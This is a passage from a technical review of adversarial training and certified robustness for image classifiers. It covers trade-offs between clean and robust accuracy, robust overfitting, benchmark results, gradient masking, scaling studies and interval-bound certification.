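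On the CIFAR-10 training images, the adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust. It lost ten points of clean accuracy only on new images, which supports the view of Yang and colleagues that the problem is poor generalisation. They reduced this problem with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With dropout, one robust method reached 95.2% clean accuracy on SVHN, against 96.7% for standard training. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout reached 86.4%, still more than seven points below standard training.

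Accuracy fell by only three points on Restricted ImageNet, but this test is easier than it sounds because it sorts photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects, instead of the full ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each pixel value could also change by only about 1.3. When Tsipras and colleagues set a limit of 2 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a similar 2.6 points, so the small perturbation set may explain much of the difference.

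*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 leading networks on the full ImageNet dataset and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The comparison is across different architectures, so it doesn't measure what a given network loses through adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues make a good case that the trade-off on these benchmarks isn't inevitable. But developers have to work with existing training methods, which do reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features, and will lose some of it when robust training rules those features out.

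### Setting the balance with TRADES

The TRADES loss lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some inputs are misclassified even without an attack. The rest are classified correctly but lie so close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, that an allowed change pushes them across it. TRADES has a term for each group:

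$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta\,\max_{\delta \in S} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, a probability for each class, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term penalises any large change in the output within the perturbation set, whether or not the output is correct. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

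When $\beta$ is zero, this is standard training. When $\beta$ is very large, the network can minimise the loss by giving every input the same output, which attacks can't change but which is useless for classification. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both extremes with a line divided into narrow stripes of alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs but gets every input wrong under attack, while one that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

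They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and tested it with 20-step PGD. Four of the results show how the exchange rate changes:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

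Giving up the first few points of clean accuracy adds a lot of robustness, but giving up more adds very little. For someone who expects few attacks, a weight of 1 or less on the robustness term is therefore worth trying before a published default such as 6. A larger network improves both clean and robust accuracy. With a wide residual network, Zhang and colleagues got 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy at a weight of 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% at a weight of 6. Standard training of the same network gave 95.3% clean accuracy.

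Researchers were still working on this gap in 2025 and 2026. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on altered images. It keeps a running average of their parameters and periodically restarts both copies from that average. A version with three copies also addresses the separate problem that training against changes limited per pixel reduces protection against changes limited by their total length.

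Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that the network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel value by less than 0.8. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and weakening the attacks by a suitable amount raised clean accuracy. Using weaker attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This suggests that part of the usual loss in clean accuracy is unnecessary for robustness. Their full method also penalises inconsistent outputs on mixtures of altered images, and they report better results than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

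Both groups claim to improve on other adversarially trained networks, which is a lower bar than matching standard training.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, developers can usually continue for as long as they like, because accuracy on new data levels off or keeps rising. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new data reaches a peak and then falls, although the loss on altered training images continues to improve. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. They measured it with PGD attacks on four image collections:

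| Dataset and limit per pixel value | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came just after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the parameter updates. Smoother schedules made the decline more gradual but did not prevent it, and they lowered the peak. Larger networks reached a higher peak but declined too.

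The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a ResNet-18, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on those images. By the pass count used to estimate training computation, a ten-step attack on 1,000 images adds less than 2% to the computation of an adversarial training epoch on CIFAR-10, and stopping early saves all the remaining epochs.

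Early stopping also changes how to interpret claims about newer methods. The published robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, well above that of PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES fell to 49.4% when trained to the end, and that plain PGD training with the same kind of network reached 57.7% when stopped at its best point. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from the choice of stopping point. The weight $\beta$ is still useful for balancing accuracy on clean images against robustness, but comparisons between defences mean little unless they use the same stopping rule.

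### Why robust training needs more data

Of the other remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. They used a standard classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled images and added these to the training data, and the best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a theoretical model in which the examples of each class scatter around a central point. In this model, a single training example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

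For example, suppose each of 10,000 features equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.5. The ideal classifier gives every feature a weight of 1. Its average score for a positive example is 10,000, and the attack lowers this to 5,000, so the classifier still almost never errs.

With a single training example, the only weights available are that example's noisy features. The errors in these weights mostly cancel out on a clean input, and accuracy is above 99.9%. But an attack lowers the score in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors don't cancel. That sum is about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,300, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging the weights over ten examples reduces the sum to about 15,100 and raises robust accuracy above 99%. More data solves the problem here, but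 no amount of data would solve it in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

Unlabelled data can also help protect clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which a standard network labels extra images and the robust network then trains on both the original and the extra images. The extra images matter, since a version that Yang and colleagues trained on only the original labelled images reached at most 85.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with dropout.

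More data doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in clean accuracy, though. Tsipras and colleagues saw the gap open up as their training sets grew, and *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) raises the same possibility. Extra data may also be hard to get. Bartoldson and colleagues could generate hundreds of millions of small photographs, but a hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease may have no comparable source.

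### Uneven losses across classes

A ten-point drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop for some classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in experiments and in theory that adversarial training can cause serious disparities between classes in both clean and robust accuracy.

This can happen even when the classes are equally common. Suppose a classifier places examples on a line. Class A is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary with the lowest average error is at 0.58, where the classifier misclassifies 0.5% of A and 0.2% of B. If an attacker can move each example by 1, the boundary with the lowest error under attack is at 0.17. On clean inputs, the classifier now misclassifies 1.5% of A and almost none of B, so accuracy falls only on the more varied class and rises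 slightly on the other. Under attack, it misclassifies 12% of A and 5% of B.

Later studies supported the finding for image classifiers. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviews four earlier studies of the disparity and concludes that adversarially trained models remained unsatisfactory even with their remedies. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) links the disparity to two imbalances: some classes are easier to attack than others, and models mistake attacked images for some classes more often than for others. Correcting both made the results significantly more even across classes.

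Another remedy, which needs less compute, is to fine-tune a robust model that has already been trained. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) does this with distributionally robust optimisation, and reports that two epochs, a small addition to a full training run, make a biased robust model much fairer with little loss of average accuracy. The results for each method come from the paper that proposed it, so a developer should measure clean and robust accuracy for each class before and after the correction.

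### Traces of the training data

Adversarial training can also make it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, explain that attacks of this kind, called membership inference attacks, work because models tend to memorise sensitive data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, raised the concern that defences against adversarial examples increase this risk. The likely reason is that adversarial training fits the model to a neighbourhood around each training example, which leaves a stronger trace than fitting the example alone.

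The accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured give a rough idea of the size of the effect. An attacker who sees equal numbers of members and non-members could guess "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. Using clean images, he would be right 53% of the time for the standard CIFAR-10 network, barely better than chance, and 58% of the time for the adversarially trained one. If he instead guessed "member" whenever the adversarially trained network classified an image correctly under a PGD attack, he would be right 75% of the time, because it does so for 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of new ones.

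This calculation supports the concern, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test with stronger inference attacks would be. The risk also appears to depend heavily on overfitting. On Restricted ImageNet, where the robust network generalised much better, the same guess would be right only 54% of the time. On SVHN, dropout would reduce the figure for the adversarially trained network from 63% to 53%. Reducing overfitting may therefore also protect privacy. A separate defence against membership inference is less certain to help, since Song and Mittal found that existing defences were less effective than their developers had reported.

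## How much security does adversarial training give image classifiers?

The best adversarially trained networks classify about 74% of CIFAR-10 images and 60% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack, while networks with standard training get almost none right. The two percentages were the top scores in spring 2026 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. They apply to attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, and they are weak evidence of how well the networks would withstand other changes to an image.

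### Robust accuracy since 2018

The table gives the best robust accuracy among models published in each year. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) also provides many of the models for download, and the ImageNet column covers these downloadable models.

| Year of publication | CIFAR-10, limit of 8 | ImageNet, limit of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.0% | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 29.2% |
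| 2020 | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | – |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 58.9% |

By April 2026, no later model had taken the lead on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a 2023 model still led RobustBench with 42.7% robust accuracy. Developers submit their own models, so stronger ones may exist that are not listed.

Most of the roughly 20-point rise on CIFAR-10 came from extra training images, real or generated. Among models that used neither, better losses, schedules and architectures raised the best score by about five points, from 53.1% in 2019 to 58.1% in 2024. On ImageNet, larger and newer architectures helped a lot. In one family of networks trained by the same research group, robust accuracy rose from 49.5% for the smallest network to 57.7% for the largest, and clean accuracy rose too.

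The ImageNet record of 59.7% robust accuracy belongs to a large transformer with 78.6% clean accuracy. The undefended ResNet-50 on the same list has lower clean accuracy, at 76.5%, but the two networks have different architectures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 35.0% robust accuracy and 64.0% clean accuracy, so the training lowers that architecture's clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

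*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares nearly all the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The 98 CIFAR-10 models average 53.4% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of their standard counterparts. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.7% robust accuracy, with a clean accuracy gap of 8.5 points. Across all four test settings, about half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a standard result for the exact one. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the exact matches alone give a gap of 7.9 points.

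### Why other defences failed

A large share of the proposed defences that need no adversarial training worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, which is called gradient masking. A defence may round off the input, so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. It may also add randomness, so that the gradient changes each time, or run a hard-to-differentiate optimisation procedure inside the network. The damaging changes to the input still exist, but PGD can't find them.

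Gradient masking fails against adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was among the nine and did not mask gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

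RobustBench records the same pattern. Where someone has found a better attack than AutoAttack, the leaderboard gives both results:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack | Network it builds on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An activation function that passes on only the strongest signals | 18.5% | 7.4% | – |
| An extra block based on differential equations | 71.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
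| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 record model | 75.3% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 72.1% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The last three defences add to networks that were already adversarially trained. Each appeared to improve its network under AutoAttack, but under a better attack each scored lower than the network it builds on. The original networks may have faced weaker attacks, so this doesn't prove that the additions did harm, but the apparent gains disappeared. For the block based on differential equations, the evaluator attacked the original network and transferred the altered images to the new one. A transferred attack that beats a direct one is a typical sign of masked gradients. The choice of column also matters for MeanSparse, which Bunzel names as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because of its 75.3%.

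Four published defences are at the bottom of the leaderboard, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%. Adversarially trained models have lost much less robust accuracy under better attacks. TRADES fell from a published 56.6% to 53.1%, the early-stopped PGD model of Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.4%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues from 45.8% to about 44%. These models have usable gradients, but an attacker who follows them often finds no damaging change, because training has lowered the loss across much of the perturbation set. Networks that have suffered catastrophic overfitting are the exception.

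Croce and colleagues accept onto their leaderboard only defences whose gradients are generally non-zero and whose output involves no randomness and no internal optimisation. They argue that defences that break these rules, apart from some with proven robustness, mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules make AutoAttack's results more trustworthy, but they also mean that the leaderboard can't be used to compare adversarial training with, say, a system that cleans up each image before classifying it. They also invite others to submit adaptive evaluations, so that developers don't just tune their defences to AutoAttack.

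### How far more data and computing can go

The 2024 record on CIFAR-10 came from a study of scale. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the benchmark remained unsolved only because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data. They trained eight sizes of one architecture, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the image generators and differed in quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two match. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results show the value of each additional image.

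They then fitted several formulas to the results. In the simplest one that includes data quality, the loss under attack depends on the number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID score $q$:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a larger network nor more images can lower it. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of parameters and images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation.

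A second fit, a straight line, converts loss into robust accuracy. Putting the published constants through both steps gives these predictions:

| Training | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, best generator | 0.70 | 74% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, best generator | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, perfect image quality | 0.48 | 90% |

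The first row describes the record run, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the original CIFAR-10 images, with one original for every seven generated. The formula agrees well with this result even though the run used a larger network and more data than the runs behind the fit. Another network reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy after training on 300 million generated images and no real ones, so the original photographs were not essential to good results.

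Data quality also affects how best to use extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images come from the best generators. With the worst generator, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network, because more poor images add little.

The predicted ceiling of 90% is close to Bartoldson and colleagues' separate estimate of people's accuracy on attacked images. They calculate that even with unlimited real data, reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as the record run used. That would take 25,000 data-centre cards roughly 3,000 years.

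The figure of $10^{30}$ is a reason to look for better methods, but it isn't a reliable forecast. It comes from extending a curve far beyond any training run to date, and it assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy continues past the observed range. A more complex formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 87% under the same relationship. The study also covers only one family of networks, one training method and one small image dataset, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on others. A more efficient training method would change the constants in the formula. There is better evidence that, with current methods, another tenfold increase in computing adds only a few percentage points of robustness on CIFAR-10.

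### When the altered image no longer fits its label

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images can't be classified correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their record model. Three people classified the altered images and then the originals, rating their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the altered images.

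On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the altered images. This was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

Some correct answers were lucky guesses, so the study counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. For example, the attack made a horse look like a dog, although it changed no pixel value by more than 8. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

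On invalid images, the benchmark counts a model's answer as wrong even when a person would give the same answer. Without these images, the record model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The model is still 17 points behind people on the cleaned test, so invalid images explain only part of its errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues corrected the model's score by removing invalid images, but they looked for these only among its failures, so the correction could only raise the score. The three people were members of the research group. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. AutoAttack would also produce different altered images for a different model, and some of those would still be valid.

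Even so, the result weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that perfect robustness must be possible on CIFAR-10 because its classes are so far apart. An altered horse can look like a dog without matching any dog photograph in the dataset, so the gap between existing images doesn't guarantee that a person would keep the same label throughout the perturbation set. Bartoldson and colleagues also found an image that their training attack had made look like something between a dog and a horse, so adversarial training may sometimes teach models labels that people would dispute.

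### Work since the scaling study

Later work has mostly improved small networks or reduced the computing needed, and the CIFAR-10 record has not changed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that adjusts a network's internal signals. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 4.99 points under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The paper also reports the best AutoAttack results among the add-ons it compares. MeanSparse had similar results until someone designed an attack specifically for it, so a developer should wait for independent researchers to test the new method with adaptive attacks before relying on the gain.

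Penalising large input gradients has become a competitive alternative to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodriguez-Munoz et al., in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), apply the penalty to unaltered images, so that small changes to an image have less effect on the output. Training needs no search for adversarial examples. Their network reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for the best adversarial training, with 60% of the computing. The method appears to depend on smooth activation functions. It gives developers who lack the computing for full adversarial training on large images a serious second option, although the four-point gap is larger than the gain reported for many new defences.

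### Changes outside the perturbation set

Robust accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation limit grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports PGD training of a small CIFAR-10 network at four increasing limits. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% at the smallest limit, then 33.3%, 22.3% and 11.5% as the limit grew. A limit of 8 is a convention, and an attacker who can make a slightly more visible change has no reason to stay within it.

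An attacker can also go outside the set when the change is measured differently, even if it looks no larger. RobustBench has a second test that limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the attacker changes them all equally, each can move by only 2.3 on the 0–255 scale, well within the usual limit of 8. If he changes only one, it can move by 127. Moving every value by 8 gives a length of 1.74, more than three times what the second test allows. Neither set contains the other, so a network trained for one has no assured protection against the other.

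The choice of architecture can give a network some protection against types of attack it was not trained on. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein trained networks on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, then tested them on attacks that limit the change by two other measures. Networks that begin with convolution layers withstood these unseen attacks better than networks that begin by cutting the image into patches. This is useful because it requires no extra attacks during training.

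Stickers and physical objects are much further outside the perturbation set. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image occupies about 2% of it, but the attacker can give those pixels any colour. A physical attack is harder to carry out because it has to work from different angles and in different light. Neither the training search nor AutoAttack includes such changes, so a high score is no evidence of protection against them. A developer who worries about stickers has to add them to the perturbation set and test against them separately.

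Natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog involve no attacker, but developers sometimes hope that adversarial training will help with them too. Croce and colleagues give a striking counterexample. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a standard network was 74.4% accurate, and three adversarially trained ones were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in the test, and their list supports this:

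| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 94.8% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial training, limit per pixel value | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial training, limit on total length | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| AugMix, training on mixtures of randomly edited images | 95.8% | 89.1% |
| Best listed, a group of compressed networks | 96.6% | 92.8% |

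Both adversarially trained networks in the table are much larger than the standard one and used extra data, so their lead can't all be attributed to adversarial training. AugMix, which doesn't search for adversarial examples, did slightly better than either with a smaller network. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network averaged 36.1% accuracy on corrupted images, below the 39.5% of a smaller standard one. If the main problem is bad weather or cheap cameras, training on those conditions is a better choice, because it takes less computing and usually doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

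Adversarial training protects better against transferred attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on images altered to fool a model with standard training. It lost far more on images altered to fool another adversarially trained model, so the spread of downloadable robust models makes transferred attacks easier.

Images altered to fool one classifier can also fool quite different systems. GPT-4 correctly labelled only 44% of the 2,629 images that had fooled the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues. Some of its errors are due to the invalid images among them. People also classified the unaltered versions but GPT-4 did not, so the experiment doesn't show how much the attack reduced GPT-4's accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that a more robust network could help an attacker produce small changes that deceive people as well.

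### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use an existing encoder such as CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system passes to a language model. An attack on the encoder can therefore affect every system built on it.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply adversarial training to the encoder alone. They start from the published CLIP encoder and fine-tune it to minimise

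$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the new one. The inner search looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest from the one the original encoder gave the clean image. Training then pulls it back. No labels are needed, and because clean images keep nearly the same embeddings, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest.

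A developer can use the same adversarially trained encoder in many products, which spreads the cost of training and makes this one of the more attractive uses of adversarial training on images. Schlarmann and colleagues report that, with the new encoder, manipulated images no longer let an attacker control the answers of the models they tested. But they trained only for changes of at most 2 or 4 to each pixel value, and some attacks don't rely on such changes. For example, a picture can contain readable instructions, which a stable embedding would pass on accurately.

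Ordinary training on more data isn't a dependable substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested encoders and classifiers that had not been adversarially trained, including on corrupted ImageNet images. A small SigLIP encoder trained on 22 billion examples failed on 37.5% of the corrupted images, hardly better than the 39.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million. DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images without captions, failed on 28.3% in its smallest version and 9.6% in its largest. Network size and the kind of training therefore matter too, not just the amount of data. These results are for natural corruptions, and a deliberate attacker would be harder to resist.

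### From a benchmark score to security

Developers know in advance what kind of attack the benchmark will use. They train for changes of up to 8 intensity levels per pixel, and the test then uses the same limit. A real attacker looks for attacks the developers didn't train for. In that respect, the published scores are too optimistic for almost any system in use.

These scores also overstate security because AutoAttack tries several attacks on each test image but can't switch to another image if they all fail. The record model's scores imply that AutoAttack succeeds on 21% of the images that the model classifies correctly. If an attacker has ten such images and any one of them would serve his purpose, the chance that at least one attack works is 91%, assuming that the outcomes are independent. With full access to the model, he can find out which one works before he sends anything. He may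 not even need to alter an image, because the model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered ones. On the same assumption, the chance of at least one mistake among ten unaltered images is 48%.

In other respects the test is harsher than real life. The test's attacker knows every parameter, can query the model thousands of times per image, and succeeds with any wrong label. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter needs a specific wrong label, one that the filter allows. If he can't see the model and the service blocks his account after a few failures, his chances may be far below 21%.

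The system around a classifier can matter more than a few points on a robustness leaderboard. Suppose an image classifier checks identity documents, and a clerk reviews one in five applications at random. Adversarial training might reduce the success rate of an altered photograph from nearly 100% to 21%. If the clerk catches every altered photograph he sees, his review alone would reduce the rate to 80%, and both defences together would reduce it to about 17%. But if applicants can retry without limit, they can keep submitting altered photographs until one is accepted, and the developer would gain more from blocking repeated attempts than from a better network.

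## What do guaranteed forms of robustness cost, and what do they guarantee?

A robustness certificate proves that no change within the perturbation set alters a prediction. Developers can get certificates for small image networks trained for the purpose, for large networks that vote over many noisy copies of an input, and for tree models on tabular data. Certified image networks lose a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value, recent certified networks classify about 35% of images correctly with a proof, and fewer than 60% of unaltered images correctly.

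### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

An attack that fails on an image has tested only a few of the allowed changes, because there are too many for any attack to test them all. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to 8 whole steps either way, the number of allowed images has 3,780 digits.

Proving robustness requires a verifier, a program that analyses the whole perturbation set at once. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the prediction is constant over the set or produces a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but may fail to find a proof even when the network is robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is correct and proven constant, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

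The lower bound on robust accuracy from certification can be far below the upper bound from attacks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained networks with the main methods for certified robustness under equal conditions, and included PGD adversarial training for comparison. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the PGD network was 72.4% accurate under AutoAttack. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them. The network may well be robust on most of those images, but it is too hard to analyse for anyone to prove it.

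### Training with interval bounds

Certified training produces networks that are easier to verify. Its basic tool is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with a range and calculates the resulting range at every layer.

Take the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the input (1, 0.5, 1) and a limit of 0.6. The three features can range from 0.4 to 1.6, from −0.1 to 1.1, and from 0.4 to 1.6. The lowest total is the worst score found earlier, −0.1. The highest combines the high ends of the features with positive weights and the low end of the feature with a negative weight, which gives 3.2 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 4.1. In a deeper network, the next operation is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 4.1 and passes to the next layer. For a whole linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, a set of ranges with centres $c$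 and half-widths $r$ becomes

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

At the last layer, the verifier calculates the largest possible value of each wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If this value is negative for every wrong class, the verifier certifies the image.

The ranges are exact for a single linear unit but loosen over successive layers. Suppose two inputs each range from −1 to 1, and a network computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) and ReLU($x_1 - x_2$). Each result lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 4. But the first reaches 2 only if $x_2$ is 1, and the second only if $x_2$ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once, and their sum in fact never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two results as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. If ten layers each doubled the width, the final range would be about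 1,000 times too wide. Mao and colleagues report that the error grows exponentially with depth.

Training on these bounds means minimising the highest loss that they allow. This is an upper bound on the worst loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound because it finds only one damaging input. Interval training needs no search, and the centres and half-widths each take about one forward pass, so a training step needs roughly twice the computation of a standard one, compared with 7.7 times for ten-step PGD. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the network must keep its ranges narrow and switches off many of its units to do so. More precise bounds often lead to worse networks, because they make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

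The best current methods therefore keep the intervals and soften them with adversarial training:

- SABR runs a PGD attack and then applies interval bounds only to a small box around the damaging input it finds.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, $(1-\tau)L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau L_{\text{interval}}$, where the developer chooses $\tau$.

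These losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds, because the PGD part can miss the worst input. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

### The accuracy of certified networks

Mao and colleagues used the same seven-layer convolutional network throughout. With standard training it reached 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

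| Dataset and limit per pixel value | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | PGD | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Intervals only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | PGD | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Intervals only | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
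| CIFAR-10, 8 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | PGD | 46.8% | about 0% | 33.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% | 28.5% |

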